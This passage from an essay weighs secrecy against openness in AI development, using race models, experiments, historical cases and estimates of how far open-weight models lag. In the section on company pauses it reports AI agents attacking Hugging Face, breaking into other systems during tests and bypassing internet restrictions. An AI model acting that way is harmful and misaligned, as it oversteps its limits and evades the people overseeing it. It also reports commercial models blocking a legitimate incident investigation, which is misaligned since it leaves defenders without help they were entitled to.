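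But the secret project also adds a team. With full enmity and µ at 2, adding a third team to two raises the risk from 33% to 50% when each team knows only its own capability. Two teams working in public have a risk of 42%, so in this case a third team that joins and persuades everyone to be secretive raises the risk overall. If µ is 10, extra secret teams make the race safer. The risk falls from about 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because it becomes less likely that every team is weak.

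Secrecy may also affect enmity, since the same paper notes that keeping knowledge private can get in the way of building trust. In the first case in the table, if openness reduced enmity from 1 to 0.5, the risk with public capabilities would fall from 0.42 to 0.23. This is lower than the 0.33 risk of a secret race in which enmity stays at 1.

None of the columns quite fits a single secret project among open ones. Its members could read about their rivals and work out how much time they had for safety, while the rivals knew nothing about them. They might use that advantage well. Rivals unaware of the project wouldn't react to it, so most of the harm would come from suspicion that such a project existed.

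The model also gives every team the same preferences, whereas people who favour a small secret project expect it to be unusually careful. If two teams have full enmity, µ is 1 and neither team knows its own capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5 in equilibrium, so the risk is 0.50. A careful team is easy to add to this case by having one of the two always insist on complete safety.

If the other team doesn't know this and stays at 0.5, the careful team wins only one race in eight, and the risk falls only to 0.44. If the other team does know, it no longer has to outrun a reckless opponent, so it can be more careful itself, and its best choice rises to about 0.82. The careful team then wins a third of the time, and the risk falls to about 0.12.

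So in this example a team's care helps mostly by changing what its rival does, which it can do only if the rival knows about it. This supports Bostrom's view that openness about safety measures and goals is desirable even where openness about methods is not. But the rival also has to believe the careful team, which will have trouble convincing anyone if it hides everything else.

### When luck helps decide the winner

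So far the team with the highest score has won for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If the states' scores are k1 and k2, the first wins with probability

exp(m × k1) / (exp(m × k1) + exp(m × k2))

where exp is the exponential function. They call m the decisiveness of the race. If m is zero, the winner is a coin toss. As m becomes very large, the higher score always wins and the results match the earlier model.

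Public information about capabilities can make this race safer or more dangerous. If the states learn that they are far apart, they compete less, but if they learn that they are close, both cut corners. Luck reduces this corner-cutting, because dropping a precaution no longer guarantees victory. As a result, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge.

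In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the race is equally dangerous with private or public capabilities when m is 6. A higher m means luck matters less. When m is 6, a state half a point ahead wins about 95% of the time, and a state a tenth of a point ahead wins about 65%. Keeping capabilities private makes this race safer only if m is above 6.

Decisiveness is high when progress is predictable and follows from resources. Secrecy may then make rivals more careful, but a small secret project will almost certainly lose. A small group has a reasonable chance of winning when researchers have to search through many ideas for one that works, but decisiveness is low in that case. A group could escape this conflict only if it had a hidden idea that was nearly certain to work and that nobody else was likely to find.

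The paper illustrates the model with several historical races:

- In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. It went on building, and had over a thousand by 1965.
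- The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in October 1957. The United States had given its own satellite programme low priority, but now hurried and launched a satellite four months later.
- South Africa worked on nuclear weapons in secret from 1971, assembled its first in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. No rival started a race in response.

The South African case favours secrecy, but that may be because South Africa's rivals weren't close to building a bomb themselves. The missile case is more worrying, because the Soviet Union hid how few missiles it had and the United States imagined far too many. Germany's rivals also overestimated its atomic bomb programme. Newsweek quoted Albert Einstein in 1947 as saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. These examples are hand-picked, and missile building wasn't a race to invent something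 dangerous, but they show that hiding a weak programme can provoke a rival as much as displaying a strong one.

This kind of mistake is easier to make with AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that people often misjudge what it can do even when they can test it.

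### Slowing down together

In both models each team chooses its level of safety once, but real developers can watch each other and respond. This considerably changes the value of information. For example, if two companies have agreed to go slowly, each needs to know that the other is keeping the agreement.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, there is some chance per unit of time of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and this chance never falls as the gap grows. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The firms can either race forever or pace themselves, which means advancing together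 no faster than safety research.

Whether firms race or pace depends on the effective hazard, a single measure of how dangerous racing is. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms can't sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and always racing is not. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

For example, if g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. In a worked example with a hazard of 0.9, two firms that are level are each worth 0.40 if both pace and about 0.34 if both race. Both would therefore rather pace, but they can stay in the race because a firm that is slightly ahead gets 0.3448 by racing at once and only 0.3396 by slowing down alone until its rival catches up.

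Secrecy then enters the analysis as a delay L between building a model internally and deploying it. The rival learns about the model only when the firm deploys it. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can therefore race unseen for that long, and it has a lead of L(1 − g) when its rival notices. If L is a year and g is 0.5, the lead is worth six months of full-speed progress. At intermediate hazards, this makes pacing sustainable only if the delay is short enough. At low hazards, pacing is unsustainable even without a delay, and at high hazards it is sustainable at any delay because racing is too dangerous even with a head start. Racing remains a possible outcome at every delay.

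A small secret project doesn't deploy anything until it has finished, so its delay is as long as the project. Unless the danger is very high, rivals can't count on it to slow down, and it can't benefit from their trust. This seems to me the main reason the one-off models make secrecy look better than it is. They include the panic of seeing a close rival but leave out the reassurance of seeing a rival slow down.

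The analysis may even understate the danger of secrecy, because in this version of the model a system creates risk only once the firm deploys it. A firm that uses a dangerous system internally for a year may cause a disaster before anyone outside knows the system exists.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) extends the comparison to more firms and quantifies it. In the model, each firm chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any firm ruins all of them. The relevant period runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

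| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| The same, with at most 12 months of delay | 30 months | 47% |

The gap is large because each of the three laboratories counts only a third of the danger it adds but keeps all of the improvement in its odds of winning. A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, while under a common rule a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. A laboratory that slows down alone also achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

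Gan takes the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that three racing laboratories put half their computing power into research. The percentages therefore aren't forecasts, and their order deserves more trust than their exact values. Gan's results also match the first model's finding that an extra competitor usually increases the danger. But they suggest that one careful developer can achieve less than in the two-team example above, where a team became much more careful when it knew its rival was being careful.

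### Races in the laboratory

Two experiments from 2026 tested how people and language models behave in a simplified race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online and matched in pairs. Each player acted as a company and in every round chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate reward. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from then on. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points.

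A player's risk of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which they had made the unsafe choice, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Only a player who won or tied for first place could suffer the setback, which wiped out all their earnings.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general willingness to take risks didn't predict what they did. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people responded to the other player's last move. When the race was level, a player who had just chosen the safe option had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to the unsafe one if the other player had just chosen the unsafe one.

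Falling behind also seemed to matter, as the paper's title says, but the evidence is weaker. When both players had just made safe choices, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Both findings came from searching the data after the planned tests had failed, so a new experiment needs to confirm them.

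Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. People had chosen the unsafe option 56% of the time in the first five rounds. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. For most models, choices varied much less from player to player than they did among people. In races with three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent effect.

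These results are hard to interpret because a model can choose a move without keeping track of the race. In tests by Pham and colleagues, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and expected payoffs 17%. Giving it the arithmetic for the current round raised its share of unsafe choices from 52% to 61%, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

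Neither experiment tests secrecy, since players could always see each other's progress. In both, a player's unsafe choices endangered only that player, whereas an AI catastrophe would affect everybody. Still, if people mainly copy what they see the other side do, secrecy would keep them from copying a rival's caution as well as its carelessness.

### What the models leave out

The biggest omission is that outsiders can find a team's mistakes. In the first model, a team chooses its level of safety, and a level of 0.9 always gives a 90% chance of success. A real team may believe that its system is 90% safe and be wrong, and an outsider might have caught the error.

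A small correction for this can reverse the results. In the first case in the table, the chance of success is 0.67 when capabilities are private and 0.58 when they are public. Suppose secrecy also hides the team's methods, and one in eight projects that would otherwise have succeeded fails because of a mistake an outsider would have caught. The chance of success under secrecy then falls to 0.58 as well. Whether one in eight is a reasonable figure depends on how often outsiders find serious mistakes.

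The newer models have a similar gap. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety research advances at the same speed whether or not firms publish. If secrecy slows that research, pacing becomes harder to sustain. In the earlier example, with a constant hazard, reducing g from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the lowest hazard at which firms can sustain pacing from 0.5 to 0.75. Firms would then race at hazards between 0.5 and 0.75, where they could otherwise have slowed down together.

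The models also take the number of teams as given and assume everybody knows it. But secrecy leaves people unsure how many rivals they have, and a company that imagines five hidden competitors may act as if they existed. No team in the models steals another's work, and no government steps in. The only bad outcomes in the models are losing and catastrophe, so they don't distinguish between a careful group that seizes power and one that shares it.

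### What a lead is worth

Bostrom's main worry about open science and source code is that they help rivals catch up, which leaves the leading developer less time to work on safety. A developer that is six months ahead can spend up to six months on safety and still finish first. If its nearest rival is a week behind, it will lose if it uses a safety method that takes longer than a week or makes its system noticeably weaker.

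The first model is consistent with this if one reads the range of capability, µ, as partly a result of secrecy. When capabilities are public, the average gap between the best two teams is µ/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams. When µ is 2, that gap is 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five. If two teams share their methods and µ shrinks from 2 to 1, the risk at full enmity rises from 0.42 to 0.67. Publishing methods therefore has a different effect from publishing progress, since a developer can disclose how capable its system is without explaining how to build it.

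Gan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about publishing methods. If every laboratory publishes all its capability findings immediately, they all advance together. No laboratory can get ahead by hurrying, and each one's research adds to a danger that it fully shares, so they all slow to the pace that a common rule would have set.

The two views can be reconciled because they assume different conditions. In Bostrom's race, a developer can gain by skipping precautions even when it and its rivals are almost level, whereas in Gan's ideal case it gains no advantage because everyone else immediately gets whatever it finds. In practice, publication takes time, laboratories keep some work private, and foreign rivals read the papers too, as Gan acknowledges. Partial openness may therefore be worse than full secrecy or full openness, because leads would be too short for a developer to pause without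 being overtaken but still long enough for developers to compete over them.

A long lead isn't always safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which a larger gap between rivals reduces the risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. A lead also improves safety only if the leader knows it is ahead, which is difficult when its rivals are secretive, and uses the lead to work on safety instead of trying to extend it.

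Anthropic has come to rely on similar reasoning. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, used to include a promise to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes sense if pausing without a lead would only let someone less careful win. But the promise no longer applies in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is strongest. Anthropic also has to judge its lead over companies that hide much of their progress.

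Companies did pause some work later that year, after security incidents involving their own models. In July, OpenAI's AI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and a hold until 28 August on its largest planned training run of that kind. Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that the company had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) a broader pause covering training, testing and tool use for OpenAI's most capable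 models.

So even in a competitive market, a company can stop for a few weeks without its rivals' agreement. That counts against the strongest version of the argument about leads. But each pause followed an embarrassing incident, and there was an obvious problem to fix. It is harder to stop when a system seems to work, the doubts are theoretical and a rival may be about to finish.

In the same month Dario Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported him, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics warned that government intervention might mostly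 protect the companies already ahead.

Public agreements don't yet change what each company gains by hurrying. The voluntary accord six companies signed at the White House on 29 September covers safety controls and audits but, as Gan notes, doesn't limit speed. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could help more, because they would shorten the time a company can race without being noticed.

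A small secret project would be outside any such agreement. Its members could slow down whenever they thought best, but nobody else could take that into account, and companies that had slowed down wouldn't know whether the project had too. These companies would keep to the agreement anyway if they thought racing was dangerous enough, but if they thought the danger was only moderate, they might abandon it because they suspected someone was racing in secret.

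## What openness gives to rivals and to people who would misuse AI

Rivals may hurry if they suspect a secret project, but publication can give them the means to catch up. The best argument for secrecy is that publication increases the number of groups that could cause a catastrophe. Suppose a published method would let any of a thousand groups build an AI capable of catastrophic harm, and each group has a one in a thousand chance of causing that harm, through malice or carelessness. If the chances are independent and nobody can stop a group once it starts, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If only ten groups have the method, the chance is about 1%, even if those groups are no more careful on average.

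Researchers call this kind of danger an information hazard, a risk that arises because true information becomes known. People who favour secrecy add that a group can publish a private result later but can't make a published one secret again. Waiting, however, also delays anyone who would have used the result to prepare a defence.

The example assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the thousand groups could not have found the method themselves and that knowing the method doesn't help anyone defend against it.

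### From a published result to a working system

At a minimum, a release shows outsiders that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward, but kept the details and the model's full reasoning private. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model of the same kind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the date of each open-weight release with that of the first public proprietary model with the same score. It puts R1 130 days behind, which is exactly the time between the releases of o1-preview and R1. So knowing that the method worked, and roughly what it was, was enough for a skilled rival to catch up with that first version in about four months.

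DeepSeek also published its method, so others did not have to guess at it. Economists call an idea about algorithms a non-rival good because one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. But Bostrom points out that copying an idea takes time and effort, so its originator is still the only one using it for a while after publishing it.

Published code saves people more work than a paper does, because it contains the small decisions that papers leave out. Published weights remove the need to train the model. People then need only the computing power to run it, which gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of the best models within a year.

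Different kinds of disclosure help different people. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are able to apply a piece of knowledge but not to discover it. Publishing a deep insight mostly helps developers just behind the leader. Releasing code helps less skilled groups, since skilled ones could have written it from the paper. Releasing a model's weights helps people who can't afford to train one.

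| What gets out | What an outsider still needs | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| News that something works | A method, code, data and computers | No |
| The method | Engineers, data and computers for training | No |
| The code | Data and computers for training | No, once others have copied it |
| The weights | Computers to run the model | No, once others have copied them |
| Paid access over the internet | An account | Yes, but customers keep the answers they collected |

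A company can train its own model on the answers a rival's model gives, a practice called distillation. Selling access to a model therefore lets rivals copy some of its ability, even if the seller never publishes its methods.

Giving access to computing power is the easiest step to reverse, because governments can restrict chip sales and data centres can cut off tenants. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from November 2026, describes tighter American rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. It cites a Reuters report that the Chinese developer Z.ai had delayed its releases as a result.

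Releasing a model's weights is an extreme form of openness. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, explained why in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Once it releases the weights, it permanently loses these options, because anyone can copy the file, share it and run it unmonitored. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. Someone who steals unreleased weights has the same freedom, but the public doesn't.

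### When a publication helps attackers more

AI researchers first argued about this at length in 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable prose. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews, so it released progressively larger versions over about nine months. Meanwhile, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version, partly to show that withholding the model was futile.

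OpenAI called its policy "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where people who find a flaw in a program usually tell the maker first and the public soon afterwards. Its critics also drew on that field. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether the comparison between AI research and computer security holds. In their framework, a publication helps attackers more if they could not have found the knowledge themselves and are able to use it. It helps defenders more if they learn something new from it, an effective defence exists, and people will adopt that defence.

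Software flaws do well on nearly all these counts. Attackers may well find the flaw anyway, programmers can often fix it completely within weeks, and automatic updates deliver the fix. Other fields do worse:

- In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building.
- Some viruses have no vaccine, so knowing how to make one mainly helps an attacker.
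- A centrifuge design helps a country enrich uranium for a bomb, but doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

Shevlane and Dafoe suspect that AI is often closer to these cases. Much AI misuse exploits ordinary social habits, which no software update can fix. For example, criminals have faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, which worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit nobody wants to give up. Software that detects fakes is of limited help, because attackers can train their systems to evade it, and checking every telephone call would require surveillance. The most likely defenders are large technology companies, which might have made the discovery themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases. They leave out the wider benefits of open science, which could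 still outweigh the harm.

Their main analysis covers deliberate misuse, but an appendix extends it to careless users, which is closer to the worry about AGI. The "attacker" is then a developer who builds a powerful system without making it safe, and the best defence is to fix the design, perhaps before publishing it. The order of discovery therefore matters, because if a method for building AGI becomes public before a method for aligning it, nobody can send a fix to everyone who is already training a system.

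Since 2020, disclosure has also come to look less safe in software itself. Firefox is an open-source browser, so its security fixes appear in public code before users receive the update. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic found that its own strongest model could do the same with many recent fixes, and concluded that anyone who has not yet updated faces a much larger threat than before. The usual case for disclosure assumed that users would receive a fix before attackers could exploit the flaw, but AI has shortened the time attackers need.

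### The graphite measurements of 1940

Physicists faced a similar choice after the discovery of nuclear fission. In early 1939 Leo Szilard asked colleagues in several countries not to publish work that might lead to a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, reporting that fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction to look possible. In the same month German physicists wrote to their government about nuclear energy.

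Szilard had more success in 1940. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Graphite was cheap, but nobody knew whether it absorbed too many. At Columbia University, Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured the absorption and found it low enough for a graphite reactor to look feasible. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the figure secret. By Szilard's account, Fermi thought this absurd and lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, sided with Szilard, and they didn't publish.

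By early 1941, Walther Bothe's measurements in Heidelberg seemed to rule out German graphite as a reactor moderator. The usual explanation is that his samples contained traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. The German programme relied on heavy water instead and got nearly all of it from one plant in Norway, which the Allies sabotaged and bombed. Fermi's graphite reactor in Chicago sustained a chain reaction in December 1942, but no German reactor ever did.

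If the American figure had been published, Bothe would have had a strong reason to suspect his samples. The physicist Hans Bethe, who worked on the American bomb, thought Bothe's error contributed greatly to the German failure. If Bethe was right, withholding the figure may have kept Germany from building a working reactor.

Historians dispute how much difference it made. Wilhelm Hanle, another German physicist, reported in 1941 that impurities could explain Bothe's result. The historian Mark Walker has argued that German army officials understood this, but judged pure graphite too expensive when heavy water seemed adequate. Germany also gave the work far fewer resources than the Manhattan Project had. Even with a graphite reactor, it would have had to build an industry to produce plutonium and then design a bomb, during a war it was losing.

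So the secret may have delayed a rival that was unlikely to succeed anyway, and Hanle worked out the likely problem within about a year without American help. The secret was also unusually easy to keep, since it was one number known to a few people. A method for building AGI would probably involve more people and more details.

### The influenza papers of 2011 and 2012

In the second case, outsiders made the decision. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely infected humans, but more than half of the people with confirmed infections had died. Fouchier's team sent its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*.

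In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government but can't forbid publication, recommended that the journals print the conclusions and leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The board thought the possible harm was too great. The journals held the papers back while officials tried and failed to find a workable way to give the full versions to researchers who needed them.

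In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization, attended largely by influenza researchers, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, mainly because publication would let health agencies watch for the same mutations in wild viruses. In March the American board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, supporting Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The revised papers made clear that the altered viruses were less deadly to ferrets than early reports had suggested, and the board no longer thought the details would immediately help anyone cause harm. The Dutch government still required Fouchier to get an export licence, which it granted in April. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June.

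Nobody is publicly known to have used the papers to cause harm. That is weak evidence that publishing was wise, because even if publishing had created a small chance of a pandemic, one would most likely not have happened. Critics also doubted that publishing would help much, since few countries analysed wild viruses quickly enough to act on a list of mutations.

The influenza board had to rule on finished experiments whose results Fouchier had already described at a conference, so it could still restrict the method but not the news that the method worked. A small secret project would have more control over both. However, its own members would judge the danger, without the kind of outside views that helped change the influenza board's mind.

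### How quickly others catch up

The value of keeping an AI method secret depends on how soon others would have it anyway. The best available evidence is how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at around three months. In May 2026, it put the lag since January at four months and described the gap in ability as similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

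The lag seems longer on cyber tasks. AISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier on a set of 70 short tasks. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched a model almost seven months older, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated attacks. Three months later, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure for GLM-5.3 using a separate index.

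| Estimate | Tasks | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

In Raschka's comparison, the best open-weight model on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was 93 days behind, while the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

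These figures give the age of the closed model that an open one has just matched, and a future open model may take longer to match today's best. In April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will make similar jumps. The Decoder reported that a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart found Moonshot's Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks. Tom's Hardware expects the general lag to grow to as much as nine months, because Chinese developers are losing access to chips and closed companies are getting better at blocking distillation. Raschka's figure, from a week later, doesn't yet show a longer lag.

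The figures also measure the lag from public release. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind those models could be considerably longer.

### What a few months are worth

The leading companies already hide most of their methods, so these lags already include the effect of secrecy. Publishing everything would presumably shorten them, though not to zero, since followers would still have to train their own models. Nobody has measured how long the lag would be if the methods were published. If it would be two months, and is five months with the methods hidden, secrecy adds three months.

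Three months could still matter near the end of a race, since the final stretch in Gan's model lasts only 18 months when three laboratories compete. But they would be much less useful to a group that hoped to finish its alignment work in private while the rest of the field made no progress.

The comparison may underrate how well secrecy works for a small hidden project. Rivals of a commercial laboratory can read its announcements, hire its former staff and train on its model's answers. A project that sells and announces nothing closes most of these routes. It could keep a method secret for years if the idea were so unusual that nobody else was looking for it, which is also when a small group has its best chance of winning. If the idea is the obvious next step, somebody else will probably find it soon.

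People who can't train their own models have to wait for someone to release weights. One developer's secrecy delays them only until another developer catches up and releases its own weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights in 2026 for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, then released them.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set aside the argument that withholding is pointless because someone else will publish, and ask which policy they would want the whole field to follow. That is sensible for a profession agreeing on its norms, since otherwise everyone can excuse themselves by pointing at everyone else. But a single project can't use that question to work out how much good its own withholding will do. At current lags, withholding a capability that others are also pursuing delays it by several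 months.

A delay helps most if defenders use it. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can strengthen their systems before similar abilities spread without safeguards. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. Defenders need to know what a system can do, but usually not how to build it. A project that hides its existence would waste most of this time, because nobody outside would know what to prepare for.

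### Openness for defenders

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, had to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on its systems. It wanted AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the commercial models it tried first blocked the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own computers, so none of the stolen passwords in the log left its systems. The analysis took hours, when it would usually have taken days.

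The Hugging Face episode is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that no outside company controls. It also shows that such a model doesn't have to be the best. CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. But the episode doesn't show that releasing weights helps defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face might not have needed an open model if the closed companies had approved it in advance as a trusted user. Hugging Face also denies that the episode is an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

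Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* counters that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both are probably right about some defenders, since a large software company can start using a new model within days, but a hospital has to wait for its suppliers.

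Openness also spreads defensive methods. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains how Mozilla used AI to find flaws. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who update late, but it released some from this work early because it thought other software makers needed to act quickly. Open weights also help alignment researchers, since some experiments require direct access to a model's internals. AISI says its researchers depend on open weights for part of their work.

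Safety methods can't always be separated from methods that make AI more powerful, though. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour, partly as a step towards alignment. It became a standard way to make language models less harmful, but it also made them much better products, which attracted money and competitors. If the researchers had kept the method secret, AI might have advanced more slowly, but other developers would have had fewer ways to control their models, and far fewer people would have discovered where the method fails.

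## How mistakes are found, and who finds them

When many people use a method, some of them run into failures its inventors would never have seen. A secret project loses that help. In one of the earlier race examples, hiding capabilities stopped being safer once one in eight otherwise successful projects failed because of a mistake an outsider would have caught. Nobody has measured the real rate, but we can work out what it depends on with a little arithmetic.

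### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a project has a fatal flaw, and each reviewer independently has a 20% chance of finding it. The chance that n reviewers all miss it is 0.8^n. Five reviewers would all miss it 33% of the time, and fifty would all miss it about once in 70,000 times. Under these assumptions, a secret team with fifty such reviewers would hardly need outsiders.

But reviewers aren't independent. People who trained together, use the same tools and hold the same theory of how AI works tend to overlook the same things. If 10% of flaws are invisible to everyone who shares a method, the chance of a miss is

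0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8^n

and it never falls below 10%, however many people look. Reviewers who use a different method, with unrelated blind spots, bring the minimum down to 1%.

| Reviewers | Chance of a miss if all share one method | Chance of a miss if half use another method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 16% |
| 20 | 11% | 3.9% |
| 50 | 10% | 1.1% |

Variety in reviewers' methods matters little in a group of ten, because the group still misses flaws it could have seen, but it matters a great deal in a group of fifty. It matters even more if the project has several flaws. With five fatal flaws, fifty reviewers who share a method find all of them 59% of the time, while fifty with mixed methods do so 95% of the time.

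On these numbers, if a third of projects start with one fatal flaw, a small secret project with five like-minded reviewers could lose about one in eight of the successes it would have had with a mixed group of fifty. With fifty like-minded reviewers, it would lose only about 3%. Much of the small project's loss therefore comes from having so few reviewers, and a large secret programme would avoid that part.

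The calculation also assumes that the reviewers look. Even without blind spots, if a thousand people are free to read the work but each has only a 1% chance of checking it, they miss the flaw 14% of the time, slightly more often than ten people whose job is to check. If each has a 0.1% chance of checking, they miss it 82% of the time. Publishing lets people look, but they also need access to the part that contains the flaw and a reason to check it, such as a salary or a paper they can write about what they find.

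### Evidence from cryptography

Cryptographers, who design codes to keep data private, have argued about secret review for much longer than AI researchers have. A commenter under *Self-improving AGI* cited their working rule of assuming that a system is insecure unless its designers have published all of it.

The Clipper chip supports the rule. In 1993 the US government proposed this chip to encrypt telephone calls while letting officials with legal authority recover the key. Its code-breaking service, the National Security Agency (NSA), designed the cipher and kept it secret. Five outside cryptographers examined the cipher in confidence and reported no significant risk that anyone would find a shortcut to breaking it.

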